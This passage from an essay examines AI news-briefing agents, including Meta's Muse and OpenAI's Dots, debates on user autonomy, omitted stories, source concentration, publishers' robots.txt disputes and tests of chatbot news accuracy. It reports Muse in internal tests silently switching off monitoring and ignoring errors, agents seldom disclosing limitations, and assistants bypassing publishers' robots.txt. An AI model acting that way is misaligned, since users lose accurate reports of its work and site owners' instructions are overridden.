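Lanier made a related point about the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell it from a human being. He argued that if machines do better over the years, either they have become smarter or people have become stupider, and the test can't show which. Similarly, when a reader is delighted with her briefing, the agent may have learned what she wants, or she may have learned to want what it sends. Lanier believed that no experiment could separate these explanations, but that claim is too strong for news. A reader could write down what she hopes to follow before she gets an agent, then a year later go back to the full newspaper for a week and see what she picks. However, a company is most likely to measure her satisfaction, which isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

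### Is an agent still an agent if its user can edit it?

Lanier anticipated an obvious reply, that users could be allowed to open the agent's profile of them and change it. He said that this would satisfy him completely, but that the program would then no longer be an agent: "You have murdered the agent by exposing its murky guts to sunlight." In his view, an agent and an ordinary filter may be identical as software. The program is an agent if the user treats it as a clever being and lets it work unsupervised, and a tool if she takes responsibility for understanding and editing what it does.

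Defenders of agents face a dilemma. A user who can't see how her agent works has given up her autonomy to it, but if she can see and change how it works, it is a tool and there is no need to call it an agent.

Maes would reject the second half. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, debated her twice in 1997. In the published version, Shneiderman and Maes's *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), he quotes with approval a rule from one of her slides: "Make the user model available to the user." She evidently thought an agent was still an agent when its user could look inside. She is right, given the ordinary meaning of delegation. A manager can read her assistant's files and correct his priorities, and he still decides how to spend the morning. Similarly, an AI agent whose profile the tenant has edited still searches, opens pages and discards them without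 her.

Lanier's argument about the user's attitude is stronger. Two people can get the same briefing from the same agent, with the same settings page. One reads the page and changes her settings when her lease runs out, while the other doesn't know the page exists. Lanier would say that only the second has an agent. That is an odd use of the word, but it identifies an important difference that a company can't remove just by adding a settings page.

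An agent that takes instructions in ordinary language only partly escapes the dilemma. The tenant can write "never leave out a deadline" without learning to program. In 1993 Maes and Kozierok had criticised agents that users had to program themselves, because the user had to see that an agent would help, take the trouble to create one, write rules in an abstract language and keep the rules up to date. Ordinary language removes the need for an abstract one, but users must still do the rest, and they are likely to neglect updating the rules.

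A 1990s mail rule that forwarded every message containing the word "meeting" did exactly that. If the tenant writes "skip the sensational stories", the result depends on what the model counts as sensational, and she can't read that anywhere. She has changed her instructions to the agent, but how it works is as unclear to her as before. She can still test an instruction by having the agent go through last week's articles again and list which ones the new wording would remove. The list shows her what the agent does with her words, even if neither she nor its makers can say why.

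### What Maes conceded

Maes accepted some of Lanier's case. In the debate, she said the charge that agents make their users dumb was true to some extent. If she never repaired her car, she wouldn't learn about cars. She didn't mind, because she wanted to learn about other things and could rely on a mechanic as long as she could always find one. She wouldn't want to fix the engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing it. She also admitted that delegating means giving up some control over details, but said that users must never feel out of control and must be able to bypass the agent.

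An interviewer for Edge pressed Maes on similar points. She replied with a version of Marshall McLuhan's remark that every extension of ourselves is an amputation. People with pocket calculators, she said, have forgotten the tricks their parents used for mental arithmetic. She was happy to lose the skill of checking whether there was milk in the fridge, but she made an exception for news. She said people shouldn't let an agent tell them exactly which articles to read, because it will give them more of what they already like until they read only one type of story.

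Maes's group had built a news agent in two versions. The first delivered only the articles it picked. The second left the newspaper whole and highlighted the articles it predicted readers would want, so that they wouldn't miss a small item on a back page but could still come across everything else. Maes, the researcher best known for news agents, preferred the second. She therefore advised against handing over selection completely, which is what people do when they ask for a daily briefing.

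Highlighting works for a newspaper because it has a fixed set of articles. An agent that searches the whole web has no such set, and a reader couldn't leaf through one that large. The closest equivalent today is probably a list of the headlines that the agent found and dropped. Shneiderman wanted to go further, with software that showed people everything at once. His FilmFinder displayed 1,500 films as points on a single screen, arranged by year and popularity, and users narrowed them down with sliders. Maes answered that this suited well-organised data and trained users, but that the web was too unstructured to display this way and people sometimes just wanted to be couch potatoes.

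Maes also said that she worked on problems where mistakes did little harm. If an agent shows someone the wrong web page, she said, it is "not a big deal". That is true of an unneeded page, but an omission can do far more harm. The highlighting version protects against omissions because the unmarked articles are still there.

An accident at one of the debates illustrates Shneiderman's main worry, responsibility. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague, Alan Wexelblat, was taking pictures with it, and nearly all came out blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the stage. Wexelblat didn't know that he had to place the subject in a small area at the centre. Shneiderman took part of the blame for not explaining this, and gave part to Wexelblat and part to the manufacturer for not warning the user. The tenant is in Wexelblat's position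 when she gives her agent a one-line request, but the agent's answer may not show that something went wrong, as a blurred photograph does.

### Friedman and Nissenbaum's account of user autonomy

Lanier argued that agents take away people's autonomy but didn't define the term. *User Autonomy* (1996), by the computer scientist Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, defines it as the capability to act on one's own decisions and to be guided by one's own reasons, desires and goals. Friedman and Nissenbaum describe a colleague, Jim, who had a video-conferencing system installed in his office and found after the first call that neither the camera nor the microphone had an off switch. He taped up an index card that he could flip down over the lens and sewed a small felt bag for the microphone.

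A year later, Friedman and Nissenbaum (1997) proposed in *Software Agents and User Autonomy* that designers judge agents by how they affect users' autonomy, as well as by the usual standards such as competence, efficiency and reliability. An agent could meet those usual standards and still undermine its users' autonomy.

Their framework covers four ways a system can undermine its user's autonomy. It may lack a capability she needs, as Jim's camera did. It may have the capability but make it too complicated to use. It may hide information about how it works that she needs to use it as she wishes. Or its makers may give her false information about what it can do.

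News filters were one of Friedman and Nissenbaum's examples of hidden information. A filter may produce very good results while its user has no idea why it overlooked certain stories. They gave some credit to agents that explain themselves through earlier cases, as Maes's did, but thought this wasn't enough. If an agent says that it left out a story because the tenant skipped a similar one, she still can't tell which similarity counted. Perhaps she skipped it because it was badly written, and the agent has concluded that she doesn't care about evictions.

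In their view, better designs show users what the designers assumed about them, let users adjust the system, and make actions easy to try and to reverse. But they thought more control wasn't always better, because a system with a hundred settings can be too complex for its user to control. They suggested starting with a few powerful controls and keeping the others easy to find.

They also accepted limits on user autonomy. A system may restrict its users for safety, whether they are malicious or just have poor judgement. A person may have to hold back some smaller desires to reach a larger goal, and common standards may remove some choices but spare people from relearning every machine. Safety could justify a news agent that showed flood warnings even to a user who had asked for no weather. It would be harder to justify one that added political stories because its maker thought the user ought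 to read them.

### The reader who never wants to choose an article again

A nurse who has always found choosing articles a chore might hand the whole job to an AI agent, read what it sends and be glad that she will never have to choose again. Whether she has lost any personal autonomy depends on what autonomy requires, and philosophers disagree about that.

On one account, a person is autonomous if she endorses the way she lives, or would endorse it on reflection. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, notes that such an account puts no limits on what an autonomous person may value, as long as she accepts the values on her own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such accounts procedural or content-neutral. On this account, the nurse can be autonomous even though she doesn't value choosing articles. If she has thought about letting the agent choose them and approves, it is carrying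 out her will.

But her approval has to be informed. If she believes that the agent reads everything when it reads only twenty pages, she has endorsed something that doesn't exist. Lanier's argument raises a harder problem, since the agent itself may have caused her approval. A defender of the endorsement account can ask whether she would still approve if she understood how her approval came about. The nurse probably would, since she disliked choosing long before she had an agent. Someone who used to love browsing and has slowly stopped missing it should be less sure that they would.

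On this account, some ways of instructing an agent are also better than others. Maes wondered in *Intelligent Software* whether agents should automate their owners' bad habits or teach them better ones, and who would define "better". An agent that learns by watching will detect that the nurse opens every story about a royal divorce. If she would rather read about hospital funding, the agent serves her habits at the expense of her aims. She can tell a current agent what she would rather read, which is an advantage over most of what Maes could build.

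The other account holds that autonomy requires suitable relations with others and real alternatives, as well as endorsement. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, draw on this relational tradition, which treats respect from other people as part of autonomy. They add that technology can affect autonomy by changing which alternatives people have.

Suppose two nurses get identical briefings and are equally happy with them. One lives in a city with two newspapers and has colleagues who argue about the news over lunch. The other's local paper has closed, and the company that runs her agent is her only practical source. If the company starts to favour its advertisers, only the first nurse can leave. On the endorsement account, the two are equally autonomous as long as both approve of their briefings. On the relational account, the second nurse is already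 less autonomous, because she depends on a company that needn't care whether she approves. An endorsement theorist could reply that she is vulnerable, which is a different problem from lacking autonomy. Either way, she has good reason to want another source.

Laitinen and Sahlgren also distinguish having a capacity for self-direction from using it, and they think a person who never uses it lacks part of autonomy. But she doesn't have to use it on everything. They grant that autonomy is more important in weighty matters than in trivial ones, and repeat the philosopher Charles Taylor's example that stopping at a red light hardly violates anyone's autonomy, whereas restricting someone's religion does. The nurse can leave the football results to an agent for life without losing anything important. She has more reason to choose for herself some of the news she needs to decide how to vote, because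 that decision is weightier.

On either account, the trouble with the nurse's plan is that she would never read the news without the agent. After ten years she may be unable to go back, because she no longer knows which outlets cover her hospital or which reporters are any good. This is Maes's amputation, and Negroponte's knob offers an easy precaution against it. The nurse can turn personalisation down on an occasional Sunday and go through a whole newspaper, which would keep her in practice and let her find out whether she still prefers the agent's choices to her own.

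## Muse and Dots, assistants that send a daily briefing

In September 2026 Meta and OpenAI each launched an assistant that can send its user a daily briefing, something close to Negroponte's newspaper with one reader. The assistants, Muse and Dots, also run errands such as booking tables, chasing refunds and watching prices, and neither is sold mainly as a news service. People who would never have set up a news filter like the one Maes built may end up with one because it comes with an assistant they got for shopping.

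### What the two assistants do

Muse came out on 8 September. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that runs on its own virtual machine, a sealed-off computer in the cloud, so it keeps working after the user closes the app. Users choose which apps it can access and whether it can send email or only read it. Muse remembers details users mentioned only once, though they can tell it to forget them. A second agent, the Sentinel, has to approve whatever Muse sends to the internet. Users can open a complete record of what Muse has done and plans to do.

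By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that about 25% of users used it daily and that shopping was the most common use. That makes about 2.5 million daily users, though probably far fewer use it for news. Most users pay nothing. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on purchases that Muse makes, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. This gives Meta an interest in what users buy, which is one reason some people want agents bound to serve only their users' interests.

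OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September for subscribers to its more expensive plans (Shivam, *OpenAI DevDay 2026*, 2026). In December it extended the service to the $20 plan and to Britain and much of Europe. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists connections to email, calendars, files and more than 10,000 plugins. Users can see what their Dot is watching in the background and delete tasks they no longer want. They can also ask it not to use a piece of information, but Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that they can't delete a single memory without deleting the whole Dot. This means a user can't simply remove a mistaken memory of what they want to read.

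OpenAI did not announce how many people use Dots. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*, so Dots could gain users quickly.

### How a standing instruction runs

OpenAI's fullest explanation of how this works is for scheduled tasks, a ChatGPT feature that can also produce a daily briefing. The user writes what she wants and when, ChatGPT proposes a schedule, and she confirms it. In one of OpenAI's sample instructions, the user asks for the top three headlines about her industry, with links to the sources, every weekday at nine.

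OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* distinguishes tasks that run at a set time from monitoring tasks, which check for changes, can use what they found in earlier runs, and notify the user only when there is a "relevant update". This suits someone who wants fewer notifications, but a lack of notifications may also mean that the model judged an update irrelevant or that the task paused automatically because it was inactive.

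In a column for Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists, a writer describes setting up a daily briefing with a single prompt. The prompt had a Dot read the homepages of the BBC and the *Telegraph* every day and send a digest, although both sites block OpenAI's page-fetching software. Muse can produce similar digests.

The columnist's request left the assistant much less discretion than the tenant's request for "what matters". Editors at the BBC and the *Telegraph* had already decided what to put on their homepages, and the Dot chose from that. The columnist could also check the Dot's selection by opening two web pages. Anyone who names the sources in this way still delegates selection, but can catch a bad selection fairly easily.

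### The hundredth briefing

The stories an assistant leaves out are much harder to check than the ones it sends. Muse's record of its actions helps a little, since a reader could find from it that Muse never visited the council's website. But she would need a reason to look, and the record doesn't show which stories Muse left out from the pages it did open.

Meta's own staff ran into a version of this problem when testing Muse. Știrile ProTV's *Meta a lansat „Muse”, agentul IA care poate trimite emailuri* reports that, in the week of the launch, Reuters saw internal posts about the tests. An agent told to watch for tickets and other things that sell out fast stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes. It ignored some errors and sometimes switched off the monitoring without explanation. Meta may have fixed this since.

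A reader who liked her first briefing and let it continue may not have meaningfully agreed to the hundredth. She could judge the first one well because she had been reading the news herself until the day before and would have noticed if a big story was missing. By the hundredth, she has lost that comparison. The assistant has also changed, because OpenAI has added to the models behind Dots since September and a Dot keeps learning about its user.

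Some invented numbers show how little the first briefing tells her. Suppose a good assistant drops something important on 1% of mornings and a poor one on 10%. A faultless first briefing has a 99% chance of coming from the good assistant and a 90% chance of coming from the poor one, in the sense that each produces one that often. The ratio is

0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1

so a good start hardly favours either. Over a hundred mornings the good assistant will drop one important item on average and the poor one ten. Even with the good one, the chance of at least one such omission is

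1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

She can cancel at any time, but that freedom does little for her if she never sees a reason to. Her consent would mean more if the assistant asked for it again every month or so and showed her a week of headlines it had dropped. Reading them would take her a few minutes and give her back some of the knowledge she had on the first day.

### A courier who asked for no politics

An assistant can also omit news when it does exactly what its user asked. Imagine a self-employed courier with an old diesel van. He finds political news depressing, so he tells his assistant, "Every morning at seven, send me five stories about cycling, films and technology. No politics."

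In March the city council votes to charge old diesel vans £10 a day to enter the centre, starting in June. The assistant searches for cycling, films and technology, and finds almost nothing about the vote except an article on a cycling site, which covers it because the money will pay for bike lanes. The assistant opens the article, classifies it as politics and leaves it out. The courier gets five accurate stories that he enjoys. In June he starts paying about £200 a month. He has missed the three months in which he could have looked for another van or joined the drivers who objected.

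The courier had listed the subjects he liked to read about, which are not the same as the subjects that affect him. Someone leafing through a newspaper to reach the film reviews sees some of both. If the courier used to read a newspaper that way, he now misses some of the news that affects him. If he never followed the news, he has lost nothing and gets five stories a day that he would not otherwise have seen.

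The courier could add a line asking for anything that changes what he pays or what he is allowed to do. That would probably have caught the charge, and a similar line would be worth including in any briefing. The assistant could also have made the connection on its own. OpenAI advertises that a Dot may flag a subscription price increase before the user asks about it, and a Dot with access to the courier's email could find his van insurance and connect it to the vote. He would have to let it read his email and accept that it will sometimes overrule his "no politics" instruction for his own good. A one-line warning with a link seems a small intrusion, and he would almost certainly be grateful for it.

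But suppose the council also votes to close a library that he never uses. Nothing in his email or calendar connects him to it, and he loses no money. Yet he votes in council elections and might have cared if he had known. An assistant that learns about people from their purchases and appointments will be better at spotting what affects them as customers than what concerns them as citizens.

### How much an agent discards

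Researchers have begun to count what AI agents discard. *Robo-Reporters* (Kraishan, Jitkajornwanich and Kee, 2026) tested four designs of AI agent on 50 journalism tasks. The easiest tasks were to check a single claim, and the hardest were to uncover conflicts of interest. Tasks of intermediate difficulty were to summarise events, build timelines and compare how outlets had covered a story. The first design worked through each task continuously, and the second used five fixed stages. The third divided the work among a software researcher, writer and editor, and the fourth revised its answer until it judged it good enough. All four used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4, and the same search tools. Each design did each task once, in January 2026, for a total of 200 runs.

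The continuous agent logged every source. On average it consulted 15.0 per task, read 6.8 in full and cited 4.2, leaving about 72% uncited. It cited high-authority sources more often than general news, and general news more often than personal blogs. It also cited 55% of recent sources and 38% of older ones. These two rates are hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 28%, which should lie between them, so the agent's preference for recent sources is more credible than the exact percentages.

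The other three designs ran on ready-made software frameworks that searched internally and kept no log of the searches, so nobody knows what they discarded. Even Kraishan and colleagues, who had set up these agents, could see only what the agents cited. Depending on the design, only 6% to 18% of the agents' outputs disclosed any limitation, and 0% to 8% mentioned something the agent had been unable to do.

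Kraishan and colleagues compare the 72% with the choices of a wire editor in a well-known 1950 study, who decided which agency stories his newspaper would print. The comparison is loose because the editor was discarding stories, whereas the agent already had its story and was discarding pages about it, many of which may have repeated one another. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which outlets a reader will hear from than of which events they will hear about. Accuracy ranged from 71% to 85%, but with 50 tasks per design, the differences could have been due to chance. The language model was also old by the end of 2026.

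All four designs cited Wikipedia more than any other site. It made up 10% of the continuous agent's citations and about 20% of the three-part team's. Over the 50 tasks, the continuous agent cited 139 different sites and the team 94, which Kraishan and colleagues treat as a difference in diversity. Most of that difference arises because the continuous agent made more citations, about 210 to the team's 125. The team repeated sites proportionally less. The mix of source types, such as news sites, reference works and government pages, did not differ significantly among the four designs. One would expect this if the model and search tools largely determine where an agent looks, but the experiment can't confirm that because it varied neither.

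Earlier in 2026, the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, examined how AI tools that people already use answer questions about the news, and found a much narrower choice of outlets. ChatGPT cited the *Guardian* in 58% of its answers but rarely cited the *Telegraph*, GB News or the *Sun*, according to City AM's *UK media giants join forces to curb AI's use of their journalism*. Neither ChatGPT nor Google's Gemini cited the BBC, although it is the UK's most widely used news source. The BBC blocks OpenAI, which may explain part of this. Still, readers should know when more than half the answers they get draw on the same newspaper.

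### When millions of people share a few models

A narrow choice of outlets is worrying when millions of people get their briefings that way, even though it might do no harm to any particular reader. The *Guardian* is a good newspaper, and someone who gets a sound briefing drawn largely from it has little to complain about.

Suppose that any given source has a 10% chance of missing an important local story. In one city, four sources serve a quarter of the readers each, and they make their mistakes independently. In another city, everyone relies on one AI model. Each reader in either city has a 90% chance of getting the story, so nobody is worse off in the second city than in the first. But the chance that the whole city misses the story is

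0.1⁴ = 0.0001

in the first city and 0.1 in the second, which is a thousand times higher.

This matters because people pass news on. Nobody needs to follow everything, as long as somebody notices each thing that needs attention and tells a neighbour, rings a councillor or writes to a reporter. In the first city, three-quarters of the readers may miss a story and still hear about it from the rest, but in the second, if the model misses it, no reader can tell the others. Lanier predicted something similar when he called agents a bottleneck.

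The example exaggerates the difference between the two cities. Real newspapers copy one another and miss the same stories, so no city has four independent sources. People who share a model also give it different instructions, so the courier's briefing would have little in common with the tenant's. But different instructions don't help if the model favours the same few outlets or has the same blind spot whatever the subject. No one has measured how large the real difference is.

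Newsrooms may add to the overlap. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026) reviews research on how AI is changing editorial authority, which it defines as the right to decide what appears, a recognised claim to knowledge, and responsibility for the result. It describes journalists increasingly deferring to language models and power moving from news organisations to technology companies. If editors use a model to help decide what is news and readers use the same model to choose what to read, the same blind spot can affect both selections.

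Their definition also helps show what is odd about the *Press Gazette* briefing. The Dot partly decides what the reader sees, and its items are credible because they come from the BBC and the *Telegraph*. But if it leaves out an important story that both newsrooms put on their homepages, neither newsroom is responsible for the omission, and OpenAI never promised to act as an editor.

The news has always concentrated attention. For decades a few broadcasters and wire agencies decided what most people heard about, and social media feeds now show many people the same video. Some concentration is useful, because people can't argue about a decision that only a few of them have heard of. AI assistants therefore don't have to be perfect to be acceptable, but they may concentrate attention more than any newspaper has. Meta is building the capacity to serve more than a billion people with Muse, and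 few editors have had an audience of that size.

Readers can also ask an agent for variety, which nobody can do with a newspaper. The tenant can tell hers to include one story each day from an outlet it hasn't used that month. The effect would be large if enough people did this. Suppose 10,000 people in a city get five stories each, and their assistants fill one of the five places at random from 200 local stories they would otherwise have dropped. Each of those stories would then reach about 50 people, which is enough for somebody to notice if it matters.

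Few readers will give up a fifth of their briefing unprompted, since most of the benefit would go to other people. Meta or OpenAI could make this the default and let users turn it off. I would put most of the responsibility on the companies, because their defaults affect what a society notices far more than one reader's choice does. This isn't urgent yet, since Muse's few million daily users mostly shop with it.

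### Publishers who have said no

The BBC and the *Telegraph* had tried to keep OpenAI's fetchers out. Website owners usually do this with a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. The file is a request, which visitors can ignore. OpenAI tells website owners that "robots.txt rules may not apply" when a user's question leads ChatGPT to visit a page, because the user initiated the visit. Meta similarly says that its software that fetches pages at a user's request "may bypass robots.txt rules". Both companies published these statements before they launched Muse and Dots, but Press Gazette reports that both assistants work on the same principle.

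Muse is also harder to keep out by other means. Much of its traffic goes through a headless browser, an ordinary web browser that software operates without a screen. According to Press Gazette, publishers can't tell these visits from human ones without expensive technology.

OpenAI's earlier documentation treated robots.txt as binding on user-triggered visits too, but the company later removed that wording, as PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* describes. According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic says its own bots respect the file, so a company can evidently offer an assistant without ignoring publishers' instructions.

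A decent argument supports OpenAI's side. Anyone may look at the BBC's homepage, and nobody thinks a reader needs permission to use a particular browser or to have a friend read the headlines aloud. If she asks an assistant to fetch a page now, it is doing something she could do herself.

The argument is much weaker for a standing instruction. The reader typed one sentence in September, and in December the assistant still visits the *Telegraph* every morning while she sleeps. OpenAI says it doesn't use its user-triggered fetcher for automatic crawling, but a daily visit on a timer seems automatic. The reader's first prompt is a poor basis for treating the hundredth visit to the publisher as user-triggered, as OpenAI does, or for assuming that she consents to the hundredth briefing.

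The Press Gazette columnist compares the assistants to someone who buys a cinema ticket and records the film, or a publican who shows customers a football match on a home subscription. Both examples involve passing something on to other people. A reader who gets a private digest is more like a busy executive whose secretary reads the papers and writes a summary, which few people consider a wrong to the papers, though the executive's office does buy them. The comparison with the publican fits the companies better than it fits their users, since OpenAI charges for a service that depends on other people's reporting. Press Gazette has a stake in this dispute because it belongs to SPUR, a coalition of more than 80 publishers that wants standard ways to state terms of use and to show when AI companies ignore them. It acknowledges its membership in *Daily Mail joins coalition of publishers taking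 on AI news scrapers*.

Colin Nagy is less sympathetic in Monocle's *AI hasn't created a new problem for publishing*. He argues that publishers who relied on Google for readers were renting an audience, and that the ones who will survive, such as the *Financial Times*, have built something people choose to return to. This is sensible business advice, but the *Financial Times* helped to found SPUR, so even a newspaper with loyal, paying readers evidently thinks it has something to lose. A poor business plan also wouldn't entitle anyone to ignore a publisher's instructions.

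A reader wrongs a publisher if she has the assistant get past a paywall for articles she hasn't paid for. If she pays for the *Telegraph* and has an assistant summarise it, it is hard to see how she wrongs the newspaper, although the columnist points out that such subscribers see fewer adverts and may become less loyal. If she asks only for headlines and links, and opens the ones that interest her, she is using the homepage more or less as intended.

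The common case is less clear. A user reads a summary of free articles, never visits the site and so never sees the adverts that pay for the reporting. This costs the newspaper only a fraction of a penny. But she relies on reporters whom other people's visits and subscriptions support, and if everyone did the same there would soon be less to summarise. Fairness seems to require her to contribute something, perhaps by subscribing to one outlet she depends on. It probably doesn't require her to check every site's robots.txt file, which most readers have never heard of. The companies that run the assistants know what the file says and have decided when to disregard it, so they bear more of the blame.

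Respecting publishers' wishes has a downside for readers, however. If Dots obeyed the BBC's block, the briefing would lose one of the country's main news sources, and most users wouldn't notice. An assistant could avoid the worst of this by replacing the article with a note that the BBC doesn't allow AI systems to read its site, and a link to the homepage. The publisher would keep control and perhaps gain a visit, and the reader would know that coverage was missing.

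Regulators have dealt with part of the problem. In 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to give publishers control over whether their work appears in its AI answers. Press Gazette's *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* says Google was testing such a control by July, but had reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from its trial AI deals if they used it. The authority also requires Google to rank results by "objective and non-discriminatory criteria", including in its AI features, and to explain how its ranking works.

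These requirements apply to Google's search service, so they don't settle whether Muse or Dots may read a site that has opted out. Extending the ranking rule to assistants would do more than the opt-out to protect readers from omissions, but it would also be harder to enforce. A regulator can search Google and see how the results are ranked, but it can't see what an assistant left out of the courier's briefing unless the company keeps a record.

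## Tests of AI assistants on news questions

Wrong answers are easier to study than omissions, because anyone can ask an assistant about the news and check the answer. Journalists, fact-checkers and start-ups have done this many thousands of times. They asked chatbots single questions and didn't test agents that send a daily briefing, so their results are evidence of how often readers get false answers, but offer little evidence of which stories readers never hear about.

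### The broadcasters' study of 2025

In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, led the project with the BBC and published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the broadcasters added some local ones. Each broadcaster told the assistants to use its own reporting where possible. Many broadcasters normally block AI companies' software from their sites but lifted the blocks for the test. Then 271 journalists marked just over 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one.

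The journalists checked the answers for false statements, misquotations, claims that the cited source didn't support, opinions presented as facts, opinions wrongly attributed to their own broadcaster, and missing context. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader, and significance was defined similarly for the other problems. Forty-five percent of the answers to the shared questions had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and context (14%).

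The 45% can include accurate answers that failed because a link led to the wrong page, so it is not the share of answers that were false. Gemini also raised the figure considerably, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other three assistants. All four had similar rates of accuracy problems, from 18% to 22%.

Many of the errors came from outdated information. In late May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, though he had died in April. Copilot's answer even included the date of his death. Copilot also said that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006.

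The BBC ran a similar test on its own in December 2024. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 in that test to 37% of the BBC's 237 in the new one. That drop is too large to be chance. But the BBC mostly used paid versions in the first test, which should have made it easier, and the second included fewer fast-moving stories, which should have made that one easier. The fall in significant accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, is small enough to be chance. All these models are now more than a year old, so the 2025 percentages are a poor guide to what a reader gets today.

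The broadcasters had a stake in the results. They compete with AI assistants for audiences, and in their report they ask for more control over how assistants use their work and want regulators to consider how prominently assistants display it. Hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism between ChatGPT and Gemini, but the journalists still knew they were marking an AI assistant's use of their own employer's reporting.

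### Propaganda, chatbots and search engines

NPR, the American public broadcaster, took part in the EBU study and a year later ran a narrower test with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), they took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, outlets aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine, so the testers asked, "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots in mid-July 2026, and all six rejected the premise of the monastery question.

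NPR checked whether each answer began by challenging the false story, analysed it accurately somewhere in the body and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did all three counted as a debunk, one that did one or two counted as muddled, and one that did none counted as a complete failure. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

Some of the other answers gave useful warnings too late. Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Someone who asks for a three-sentence summary would probably never see that paragraph.

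NPR also looked at what people would have found with a search engine. It failed a page of search results only if every relevant link repeated the false story uncritically. This standard was generous to the search engines, because a reader can easily click on a link that repeats the story, but the chatbots still failed less often. One of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have raised the group's failure rate on Russian stories. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary links. Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the stories most of the time.

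Google objected that such questions are rare. The objection is fair, since the test measured how chatbots perform when a government is trying to mislead people, and most news questions are easier. NewsGuard also advertises its services alongside its audits, so it benefits when people worry about false claims.

NewsGuard's audits also show how much the results of a small test can vary. According to its *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), leading chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time in July 2025. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) put the figure at 35% in August, up from 18% a year earlier. The claims that NewsGuard happened to pick in August were probably harder, since chatbots can hardly have become so much worse in a month. If so, the doubling over a year doesn't mean much either.

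### The same 22 questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested whether chatbots give the same answer twice. Its staff asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers for factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on contested subjects. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from this benchmark. The models were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and the questions began in mid-July 2026, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*.

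Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. But several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and some presented old information as current. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, though Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models gave the right year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others.

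One of Gemini's errors would be very hard for a reader to spot. On 4 August it reported that 12,210 migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of the year. Full Fact worked out where the number came from:

14,526 − 2,316 = 12,210

The first figure was the total up to 1 August and the second was the total for July. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes people who arrived on 1 August. No official source had published the result, so a reader could not have found it by searching.

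Asking the same 22 questions every day for 70 days produces 1,540 answers per model, which shows how consistent a model is but says little about how it does on other subjects. Full Fact also has an interest in the results, since its report argues that AI companies need independent auditors and offers its own benchmark as part of the solution. Still, this design comes closest to the tenant's situation, because her agent also repeats one task every day. If she had tested it only on a Monday, she could have missed the errors it made on Sundays.

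### Why the error rates run from 5% to 40%

Newer tests from around the American midterm elections of November 2026 seem to contradict one another. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, found at least one factual error in almost 40% of eight models' answers about the election. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit, tested seven chatbots in October and found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers.

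Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) compares the two figures and notes that AFP didn't report how many questions Forum AI asked or how it scored the answers. Part of the gap probably comes from what each group counted. IFPG's figure rises to 10.9% when misleading claims are included, and to 13.9% for outdated or inaccurate answers to questions about how to vote.

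De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, found a similar spread within a single test. They asked six models about voting in ten states in June 2026, and 29% of the answers to ordinary questions in English fell short. More than half of those were right on the main point but left out a detail the voter needed. Only 12% of all the answers were outdated or wrong. They chose the states partly because the rules there had changed or were in dispute, so even 12% may be too high for the country as a whole.

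Length matters as well. Suppose an answer contains 20 checkable claims, each with an independent 2% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

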